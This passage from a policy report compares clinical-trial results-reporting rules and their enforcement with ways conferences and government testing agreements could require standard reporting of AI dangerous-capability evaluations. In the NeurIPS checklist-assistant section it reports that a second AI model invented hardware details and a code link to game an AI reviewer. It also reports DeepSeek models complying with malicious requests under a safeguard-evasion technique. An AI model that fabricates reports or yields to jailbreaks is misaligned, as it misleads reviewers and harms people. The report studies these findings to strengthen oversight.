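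The tables cover how many participants joined, left and finished; their characteristics at the start; the primary and secondary outcomes, with any appropriate statistical tests; and harmful events. Readers can find the number of dropouts in the same place for any two trials, and a reviewer at the library can return a submission that has a gap or an obvious inconsistency. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that none of these reporting requirements dictates how to run a trial. STREAM likewise doesn't dictate how to run AI evaluations.

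*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) cites research that found results on the registry to be generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than journal articles. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the journal article in 74% of the late-stage trials it examined from high-impact journals. A discrepancy doesn't show which version is wrong, but without the registry there would have been no second version to compare with the article.

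But fixed fields have not made all results comparable. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined completed trials designed to show that one treatment was better than another. Only half of those with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value for the first primary outcome. The law did not appear to cover nearly half of the studies with results, so this figure doesn't measure compliance. It is still a warning for people drafting reporting rules, because sponsors choose what to measure and how. The sponsors of two antidepressant trials can both fill in the outcome table but use different depression scales, and AI developers' pass@k scores have the same problem.

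### How often sponsors obeyed

The 2007 law was so unclear about which trials it covered that researchers could not measure compliance properly. The government clarified this in a regulation known as the Final Rule, which it published in 2016 and put into effect in 2017. The first trials under the rule were due to report in January 2018.

The Final Rule tied its definition of a covered trial to fields in the registry. DeVito and colleagues could therefore write software that downloaded the entire database, picked out the trials whose results were due and checked whether they had been reported. They excluded 666 trials with official permission to report later, and left out doubtful cases to avoid accusing anyone wrongly. By September 16, 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these on time (40.9%) and 2,686 in total, on time or late (63.8%). The rate of on-time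 reporting had not improved since July 2018.

The law appears to have changed behavior. Submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, and sponsors took a median of 424 days to report, only 59 days past the deadline. For comparison, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' due trials had no results on the registry in October 2020. US law covered only four of those unreported trials. British universities differ from American drug companies, so the law can't explain the whole gap, but it is hard to believe that sponsors would have reported 64% of the trials without it.

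Compliance varied widely between sponsors. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjustment for other trial characteristics. They were nearly twelve times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help. This fits the pattern better than the idea that sponsors fail to report mainly because they have something to hide, although some surely do.

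### Fines that nobody has paid

The Final Rule allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for each trial, which adjustments for inflation had raised to $12,103 by 2019. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no record of a fine or any other enforcement under the rule. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and would concentrate on higher-risk trials and on sponsors with a history of violations.

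In August 2020 the FDA published its procedure for imposing fines. The agency first sends the sponsor a private warning, called a Pre-Notice, which allows 30 days to act. If the results are still missing, it publishes a Notice of Noncompliance and allows 30 more days. It decides whether to seek a fine only after that. The maximum is $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day, as Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) explains.

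The FDA issued the first Notice of Noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices and no fines. Six of the notices had a response letter, dated about three and a half to ten months after the notice. Since a notice gives the sponsor only 30 days to comply, the FDA seems to have been patient even with the few sponsors it notified.

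FDA became more active in 2026. On March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In April it announced that its own analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to be covered. The equivalent figure in the 2019 data was 36%, but the two analyses used different methods, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The agency had also sent 232 Pre-Notices by April, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026).

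FDA notices to individual sponsors seem to work even without a fine. UAEM, which campaigns for access to medicines, is very critical of the agency's record but found that the notices it did issue were highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. However, the FDA issued very few notices and chose which cases to pursue. DeVito and colleagues argue that compliance will improve only when regulators fine offenders routinely. They may be right, but nobody can test this claim until the FDA fines a sponsor.

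Outsiders do much of the monitoring. The Oxford group behind the 2020 study runs a public website, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that names each overdue trial and ranks sponsors. Its home page, with data current to November 3, 2026, reads: "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance. So we are, here." The group can do this only because the registry shows which trials exist and when their results are due.

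### Trials behind approved drugs

Compliance was far better among trials that companies needed for drug approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials of neuropsychiatric drugs from before and after the 2007 law. Companies had registered 65 of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for 10. They registered and posted results for all 41 later trials.

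Reporting in journals also became more complete and less misleading. Of 29 earlier trials without a clearly positive result, 10 went unpublished and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials of this kind were published, only one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials is a small sample, but the rise in posted results from 10% to 100% is too large to dismiss.

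These trials supported approvals between 2005 and 2014, so the companies complied before the Final Rule existed and years before the first Notice of Noncompliance. The approval process is the likely reason. A company applying for approval has to certify that it has met the registry's requirements, and FDA's *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* treats a missing or knowingly false certification as a separate violation. The FDA also reviews the trials themselves as evidence that the drug works. A company that has invested years in a drug is unlikely to risk problems with its application by leaving results unreported.

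The study leaves out failed drugs, whose sponsors have the least to gain from reporting. That probably explains much of the difference between 100% in this study and 64% among all covered trials.

### Which features seem to have mattered

| Rule | What a researcher or company risked | Who checked the content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT endorsement | Usually nothing | Often unclear | Modestly better reporting on most items |
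| ARRIVE request at PLOS ONE | A short delay | Nobody | One of 38 items improved |
| Editors' registration rule | Rejection by leading journals | Journal editors | Registrations up 73% in five months |
| Section 801, all covered trials | A notice and a possible fine | Library reviewers | 64% reported, 41% on time |
| Section 801, trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs | Trouble with a drug application | Library reviewers and the FDA | All 41 reported |

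Reporting requirements had the strongest results when somebody could withhold an approval that the researcher or company needed. Leading journals could refuse a paper, and the FDA could hold up a drug. PLOS ONE could also have refused papers, but it let authors proceed without a checklist. Whoever holds this power also has to be willing to use it.

A compulsory reporting rule is only as effective as the check that enforces it. Editors could easily confirm that a trial was in a registry, so the registration rule worked as a check that an entry existed. If PLOS ONE had rejected every paper without a checklist but still read none of the checklists, it would probably have received more of them without much improvement in reporting. The library's review of trial results is more demanding, though it can't confirm that a sponsor's numbers are true.

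Fixed fields make reporting easier to check. DeVito and colleagues assessed thousands of trials with software, while the ARRIVE researchers needed 42 trained assessors to read 672 papers. Fixed fields also let outsiders check reporting when the regulator won't. But fields alone don't ensure that sponsors report, and the sponsors of more than 1,500 trials left them empty.

It is less clear how much fines matter. Sponsors reported most of the trials without ever seeing a fine imposed, and companies did so more often than universities. That may be because companies have larger compliance departments, depend on the FDA for other things, or take the threat more seriously. But an unused fine evidently wasn't enough to get the remaining trials reported. The maximum penalty is a poor guide to how well a fine deters, because that also depends on how likely a regulator is to impose it.

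### How far the comparison with AI goes

Trialists need someone else's permission to publish in a leading journal or sell a drug, but an AI developer can post a system card on its own website and release the model the same day. No editor reads the card first, and a rejected paper would not delay the product. AI therefore lacks the features that worked best in medicine. A rule could make a complete report a condition of release, but that would be a much bigger intervention than requiring a report. Without that condition, the closest precedent is section 801 as it applies to trials in general, where more than a third of the trials due to report results by September 2019 had reported none.

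Compliance may be better in frontier AI than it has been in medicine. The medical sponsors with the worst reporting records tend to be small or inexperienced, and many are universities. Frontier developers are more like the big drug companies, because they are large, release models repeatedly and already employ people to write system cards. There are also so few of them that a regulator could read every report in full and call the company about each blank field, whereas the FDA had more than 3,000 trials to follow up in March 2026.

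A more serious difference is that nobody keeps a register of AI evaluations. DeVito and colleagues could count missing results because 4,209 trials had a public entry and a due date. When a developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation and leaves it out of the system card, outsiders cannot tell. A rule listing required items would reveal that a report left out the number of attempts at a test, but not that it left out a whole test. Medicine addresses this by registering studies before they start. An AI developer could similarly file a list of planned tests with a regulator, including the result that would change its release decision, and then account for each test in the final report. Developers run many informal tests while they build a model, so the rule would have to define which ones count.

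Deadlines also need to be shorter for AI evaluations. A year is reasonable for a drug trial whose results will be useful for decades, and the law lets a sponsor delay results for an unapproved product by up to two more years if it files a certificate before the original deadline. An AI developer may have replaced its model by then. The delay certificate is still worth copying, with a shorter delay, because the sponsor has to request secrecy in advance and give a recognized reason, unlike a developer that leaves a field blank.

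Medicine also relied on several bodies. Editors, the FDA, the library and research funders each had something trialists wanted, and a company that could ignore a journal still needed the FDA's approval. AI conferences and journals have their own checklists and can reject papers, but this affects only developers and researchers who want to publish there.

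## Requiring items at AI conferences and journals

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. Leading ones include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning in general, and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology. To get a fact reported, the organizers can put a required field in the submission form, add a question to a checklist or tell reviewers to look for it. They can also reject a paper without review (desk rejection). Any of these can make an item binding, but only if authors face a consequence for giving no answer or a bad one.

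### The NeurIPS and ACL checklists

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Authors attach it to the paper, answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question, and add a reason of one or two sentences. The organizers desk-reject papers without the checklist, but an answer of "no" or "N/A" is generally not a ground for rejection. NeurIPS calls "no" "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, such as that error bars would have taken too much computing. "N/A" can mean that the question is not applicable or that the information is not available, so readers can only use the written reason to tell a paper with no experiments from one whose authors didn't keep the records.

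ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the ACL conferences, includes a similar checklist in its submission form. Authors who answer "yes" name the section that contains the information, and those who answer "no" give a reason or supply what is missing. Answering "no" is not a ground for rejection here either, but the service desk-rejects papers that "systematically fail" to give sections or reasons. Incorrect or misleading answers can also lead to desk rejection, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Since EMNLP 2025, one of the main ACL conferences, accepted papers have included the completed checklist as an appendix, so anyone can read the answers.

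The table shows the wording in each checklist that comes closest to the five sample items.

| Sample item | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and safeguards | "state which version of the asset is used" | "state which version of the asset you're using" | Whether safeguards were on |
| 2. Attempts and scoring rule | No close question | "whether you are reporting the max, mean, etc. or just a single run" | The average single-attempt score; the treatment of refusals |
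| 3. Tools, prompts and other help | "all the training and test details" necessary to understand the results | "the implementation, model, and parameter settings used" | A list of tools; the full prompts |
| 4. Number of questions and uncertainty | "error bars suitably and correctly defined" | "relevant statistics like the number of examples"; error bars | One kind of uncertainty range for all papers |
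| 5. Human score and decisive result | None | None | The whole item |

The NeurIPS question on safeguards concerns the responsible release of risky data and models, so the answer would not show whether a model's safeguards were on during a test. Both venues also have questions about human participants, which cover matters such as instructions, pay and ethics approval. These questions do not require an explanation from authors who never compared the model with people.

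The ACL question about maximum and mean scores comes closest to being enforceable, because two people reading the same paper would usually agree on the answer. The NeurIPS question on error bars is also fairly precise, but it doesn't make results comparable, because NeurIPS accepts bars of either one or two standard errors if the paper labels them. For a model that gets 20% on a 100-question test, one standard error gives a range of 16% to 24%, and two give a range of 12% to 28%.

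### Rules for evaluation papers in 2026

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers on evaluation, which it broadened in 2026 and renamed Evaluations and Datasets. The call for papers requires authors to submit working code if their main contribution is software for others to reuse, such as a benchmark suite. For evaluation toolkits, NeurIPS instructs reviewers: "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided". The rule for benchmarks is less clear, because the same instructions only "strongly" encourage code for papers on benchmark design. Authors who test existing models without building a reusable tool can leave out the code if reviewers can judge the claims from the paper. This exception would cover most dangerous-capability results.

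The track is stricter about new datasets. Authors must describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable format whose fixed fields include known biases, limitations and intended uses. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) offered authors an online editor for the fields and a validator that checks the finished file. After the deadline, the organizers desk-rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file. Reviewers then received an automated report on each remaining file and had to flag empty or placeholder text, which could still get the paper desk-rejected.

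This resembles the US trial registry, except that the consequence comes sooner because the organizers can reject the paper within the same review cycle. However, the fields describe the dataset, not how models perform on it. The file can accommodate the number of questions, but would need new fields for the number of attempts because that belongs to a particular test run.

ICML and ICLR require less. ICML's 2026 author instructions contain no reporting checklist, though ICML encourages authors to submit code and promises to consider reproducibility in decisions. For its 2027 conference, ICLR recommends a reproducibility statement but requires a statement on how the authors used AI in their own work. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists the tasks that authors must disclose, such as generating synthetic data or interpreting results. In the sample statement, authors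 say which of these tasks they used AI for, which they did without it and which don't apply. Authors may choose another format, but the organizers have clearly accepted the principle of itemized disclosure, which they haven't applied to evaluations.

ICLR (2026) also showed that a large conference can enforce a narrow, checkable rule. The organizers used software to look for references that AI had invented. It raised many false alarms, including when authors had translated the titles of foreign-language papers they cited, so at least three people reviewed each flagged submission. The organizers desk-rejected every submission with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal. They could use much the same process to find submissions that don't report the number of attempts.

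### Two models from journals

Nature Portfolio, the publisher of *Nature* and its sister journals, requires authors in the life sciences and some other fields to complete a reporting summary, which it publishes with the paper. Authors must confirm that they have given the exact sample size and stated whether they measured separate samples or the same one repeatedly. An AI version would show whether 100 attempts came from 100 different questions or from ten questions attempted ten times each. Reporting improved after Nature introduced an earlier checklist, but editors were heavily involved, so the form alone may improve reporting less.

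REFORMS, a checklist for science that uses machine learning, is closer in subject to AI evaluations. It covers uncertainty and leakage between the data used to train a model and the data used to test it. But its creators can't reject papers, so a journal would have to adopt the checklist and decide which gaps in reporting are serious enough for rejection.

### What authors do with the checklists

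The first large study of an AI checklist was fairly encouraging. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined 10,405 responses to a checklist that the ACL conferences introduced in 2020. After the checklist was introduced, authors reported more on several items, including summary statistics and the settings used to train their models. Papers with more "yes" answers were also accepted more often. Reporting may have been improving anyway, and good papers probably meet more of the checklist's items. Still, an author who learns that "yes" answers are associated with acceptance has a reason to answer "yes" whether or not it is true.

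A newer study shows that some authors fill in the form carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025. At the main conference, 58% of the answers were "yes", 11% were "no" and 31% were "N/A". Of 2,074 explanations for a "no", 213 were blank and another 721 had ten words or fewer, together about 45%. The blanks are stronger evidence of carelessness, because a short reason can be a good one. ACL Rolling Review threatens to desk-reject papers that systematically leave out reasons, yet about one in ten explanations for a "no" was missing from the papers it let through.

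Some authors also contradicted themselves in their checklists, for example by answering that they had used no data, code or models and then that they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one such contradiction in 281 of the 1,809 main-conference papers, or 15.5%, although their abstract gives a figure of 6%. They recommend a form that requires a reason to be filled in and disables the follow-up questions after a "no". Both changes would take little effort and add no work for reviewers.

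Checking whether a "yes" is true is much harder. Jinnath and Zhao gathered the sections that authors had cited but did not systematically check whether those sections contained the information. They noticed that some authors had answered "yes" on potential risks but cited a passage that covered only technical limitations. In 132 checklists, authors cited the same few sections repeatedly. The worst had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, so a reviewer would have had to search long stretches of text for each fact.

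Neither study measured how often reviewers consult the checklist, so it is unknown how many would use it. The NeurIPS template tells authors that reviewers will have to take the checklist into account, but the evaluation track's instructions to reviewers only tell them to "feel free" to use it.

### An AI checklist assistant at NeurIPS

AI could do some of this checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of an assistant built on GPT-4, which compared each checklist answer with the text of the paper and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered to use it and made 234 submissions covering 184 papers, and reviewers did not see the results.

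Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. But authors described problems in 52 survey responses, including inaccuracy in 20 and excessive strictness in 14. The assistant recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission, so a conference could not have used its warnings to identify bad reports.

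Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had a second AI model rewrite the explanations in the checklists without changing the papers, and allowed it three attempts. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. For example, the second model invented a description of the computer hardware and a link to a code repository, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

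The models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4 and would probably detect that the hardware description was missing from the paper. But even a better model could not catch every false answer by comparing the checklist with the paper. If authors made ten attempts per question but reported one in both documents, only the test logs could reveal it. For now, NeurIPS bars reviewers in the evaluation track from using AI, although the main track ran an experiment with approved AI support in 2026.

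The evidence favors replacing yes-or-no questions with fields for the facts themselves. For item 2, a conference could use wording like this:

> For each model score in the paper, enter the number of attempts per question, the rule for combining attempts, the treatment of refusals and the average single-attempt score. Enter "N/A" only if the paper contains no model scores. The form will not accept a blank field. The organizers will desk-reject a paper if these entries contradict its text.

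Authors could comply without running more tests, because anyone who made several attempts already has the results of each one. Software could also collect the entries from every paper into a table, which would be far more useful to readers than thousands of answers like "yes, see section 4".

### How far peer review reaches

A conference or journal can require reporting items only in papers submitted to it. Nobody appears to have counted how many dangerous-capability results go through peer review, but system cards normally do not. For example, OpenAI itself published the GPT-6 Astra system card.

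Conferences would be a poor fit for system cards even if developers wanted to submit them. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS accepted full papers until May 6 and announced its decisions 20 weeks later, on September 24. ICLR has scheduled 12 weeks for the same process in 2026. A NeurIPS paper can have only nine pages of main text, too few for a long system card. NeurIPS also hides authors' names from reviewers by default, and a company could hardly report on its own new model without revealing its identity.

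Journals are more flexible than conferences, and peer review can lead a developer to disclose more. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, to which the company had added details about training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. But DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to download about eight months earlier, so the extra details came too late to influence the release.

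Benchmarks go through peer review more often than the scores developers report on them. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, appeared at ICLR in 2025, and Anthropic has reported results on it in system cards. ICLR's reviewers could ask the makers of Cybench to explain how the test worked, but they had no say over how Anthropic would later run it or describe the score.

Conferences have some influence over frontier developers because many of the developers' employees publish papers and want to continue. If NeurIPS required single-attempt scores, those researchers would probably build them into their evaluation software, and the developer could then easily copy the figures into a system card. Individual researchers can also face serious penalties. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication and inform the authors' institutions if the authors violate its code of ethics, which includes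 a duty to provide enough information to reproduce the results. However, conference rules don't oblige a developer to put the same facts in its system card.

### Indirect leverage

A venue could try to influence system cards through the benchmarks that developers use. For example, NeurIPS could accept a new benchmark only if its makers specify how to report a score, including the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Developers could ignore the format, but readers would at least have a standard to judge them by. SecureBio's advice on which form of the Virology Capabilities Test to use came too late for o3. Under a conference rule, the format would be ready before the first developer ran the test.

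Benchmark makers could make the reporting format a condition of using their test. NeurIPS already asks authors whether they have respected the license and terms of use of other people's data and code, so its reviewers could treat a breach as a defect in a paper. Outside the conference, the makers would have to enforce the terms themselves. This is most realistic for a private test, because they can deny access to a developer that leaves out the required facts. They may hesitate if they want leading companies to keep using their benchmark, and a developer that objects can build its own benchmark.

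Conferences and journals could also require papers that cite a developer's score to include details of how it was obtained. Authors who mention Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, for example, would have to add the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If the developer hadn't disclosed the number of attempts, authors would write "not reported". Academic papers often quote developers' scores, so readers would see the omission in many papers. The rule would burden researchers who had no part in the omission, though, and some would write "not reported" without looking very hard. A shared database of scores and test conditions would reduce the work and the errors.

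Both approaches would pressure developers through their reputations but would not require them to disclose anything. They are still worth trying because a conference can adopt them without new legal powers or the developers' consent.

### The five items under the strictest rule

The strictest of these venue rules applies to authors who introduce a dataset and reusable software together in the NeurIPS evaluation track. They must provide working code and a valid Croissant file, make the data available to reviewers and complete the general checklist. A developer submitting a new dangerous-capability benchmark under this rule, along with scores for its own model, would have to meet all of these requirements.

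| Sample item | What the rule would probably secure | What the developer could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and safeguards | The model's name | Whether it matched the released version; which safeguards were on |
| 2. Attempts and scoring rule | The scoring method in the code | The number of attempts behind the published score; the single-attempt average |
| 3. Tools, prompts and other help | Standard tools and prompts in the code | Extra help used for the published score |
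| 4. Number of questions and uncertainty | The number of questions in the dataset | The uncertainty range, with a reason |
| 5. Human score and decisive result | Nothing | Both |

Only the number of questions is reasonably certain to be disclosed, and even that might not match the number used, because the developer might have tested its model on a subset. The code would reveal much about items 2 and 3, but someone would have to read it and trust that the developer had used the same settings for the published score. Disclosure of the rest could depend on whether a reviewer demanded it. The data requirement could also be a problem for a biology test with hazardous questions, although NeurIPS allows restricted access in rare cases for ethical or public-interest reasons.

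The organizers could close most of these gaps with a few extra fields and the validator they already use.

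## Requiring items through government testing agreements

A company can release a model without submitting anything to a conference, but several leading developers already let government staff test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, NIST, does this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Both work by agreement with the developers, and either government could try to write the five sample items into those agreements.

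### How a testing agreement works

The developer gives the testers access to a model, usually before its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the newest US agreements in May 2026, describes the testing. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI runs the evaluation, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Some testing can take place in classified environments. CAISI can also assess a model after release.

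When CAISI runs a test itself, it knows the number of questions and attempts and which tools the model had. It depends on the developer for the exact model version. It also needs the developer for half of item 5, because only the developer knows what result would have changed its release decision.

Government testing produces a second set of results, separate from those in the developer's system card. CAISI could have a complete record of its own hacking test while the system card left out the number of attempts behind the developer's scores. An agreement could cover both sets by requiring CAISI and the developer to publish their results in the same format. Nothing public suggests that any current agreement does this.

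### The US agreements from 2024 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson called the two older partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, is usually a statement of intent that neither side can enforce in court.

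The government does not appear to have published the full text of the current agreements, and the May announcement does not answer the most important questions about disclosure.

| Question | Answer in NIST's May 2026 announcement |
|---|---|
| What does the developer supply? | Access to models, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| When? | Before release, with further assessment afterward |
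| Who runs the tests? | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies |
| Who owns the results? | Not stated |
| Who may publish them? | Not stated |
| What must the developer report about its own tests? | Not stated |
| What happens if the developer withdraws? | Not stated |

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It does not appear to have published reports on most of these evaluations. The terms of the agreements are also easy to change. A new administration renegotiated them without legislation, and outsiders cannot compare the old terms with the new ones.

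### What the public evaluations look like

The US and UK institutes showed in 2024 that a testing agreement can lead to a public report. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 for abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with other models. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The institutes published these results in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so the report helped readers judge the release but came too late for outsiders to object beforehand.

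CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is a better example of a shared format. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks. In one test, which used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Readers can compare these figures because the same tester measured both, but they can rarely make such comparisons using developers' system cards.

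But CAISI didn't need an agreement for this comparison, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and the American models were already on the market. A common format makes results comparable, but a government tester still chooses its questions with its own interests in mind. This evaluation, for example, also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The UK could provide a second opinion if developers keep giving UK AISI early access to their models. According to press reports in September 2026, the US government asked developers to let US agencies test new models first. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether US policy prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If UK AISI got a model only days before its release, it would have little time to check the American results.

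### A federal framework that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate testing process for models with advanced hacking abilities in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. National security agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply to the government's access. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

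According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the process was for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for each new version. Sacks also welcomed the cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, which he said would let companies take part without delaying releases. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders could not tell whether a report was missing because the model fell below the threshold or because the developer declined to take part.

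Officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. Its tests assess cybersecurity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so they would not produce results on biological weapons. The administration also planned to exempt cheaper models that anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

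The administration then decided not to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of companies, and that people in the industry worried other companies might stay out because they knew too little about it. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it did not require anyone to release results or reveal who had taken part.

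The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on September 1 for information about the framework, its legal basis and the participating companies (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's index, which lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a draft of the executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of its internal deliberations. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the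 government refused despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast information just because it is unclassified. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary, accepts that some details of the tests must stay secret but argues that the government could publish the rest, including the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. This argument is convincing for reporting items, because an attacker would learn nothing about the questions from a form with a field for "attempts per question".

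The seven pages may already contain such a form, but it would not be public disclosure, because readers could not see the answers or the list of facts the developer was supposed to provide.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

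1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that also assesses whether they work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The third layer, as worded, covers the company's controls rather than its evaluation reports. An auditor could conclude that a company monitors its models well without looking at how the system card presents a virology score. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the Accord does not require the company to publish the findings. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could therefore hire six different auditors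 whose conclusions readers couldn't compare.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to adopt the five items, but they would be free to abandon the items later. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It does mention that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

In December the White House announced that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.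 The deadlines will make it easier to see which companies have hired an auditor, but they don't require companies to report any facts about dangerous-capability evaluations.

The Accord and the CAISI agreements also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May.

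### What a single tester could achieve

Government testing could remove the misleading difference between the 20% and 89% scores that the two developers reported for equally capable models, because CAISI would give both models the same number of attempts at the same questions. CAISI could also repeat a test from a developer's system card to check whether it got a similar score. Journal editors and conference reviewers can't do this for an unreleased model, because they don't have access to it.

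CAISI would still need the developers' help with elicitation. Like ARC Prize, it could publish two scores for each model, one from a common setup and one from the developer's own.

### Consent, confidentiality and the freedom to leave

A reporting format that depends on agreements can include only the items developers accept. If four companies agreed to publish a single-attempt score and the fifth refused, CAISI could drop the score for everyone or publish a comparison without the fifth company. It could also terminate that company's agreement, but the government would lose early access to the company's models. The company could still release them, unlike a drug maker without FDA approval.

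Developers cooperate partly because the testing is confidential. A company is more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if it trusts the testers not to publish the model's weaknesses. If CAISI insisted on full publication, it might get less access and learn less. Accepting secrecy may be sensible for a government that mainly wants to know about threats, but it removes most of the benefit of using these agreements to get comparable public disclosure.

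Developers may not be entirely free to refuse testing, even when the agreements are called voluntary. Conner calls the federal framework a "de facto" licensing system. Homeland Security Newswire treats the administration's export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case of officials judging a model unsafe to release. A company that fears such measures may agree to a test it would otherwise decline. But officials apply this pressure case by case and often in private, so it is a poor way to get the same information from every developer.

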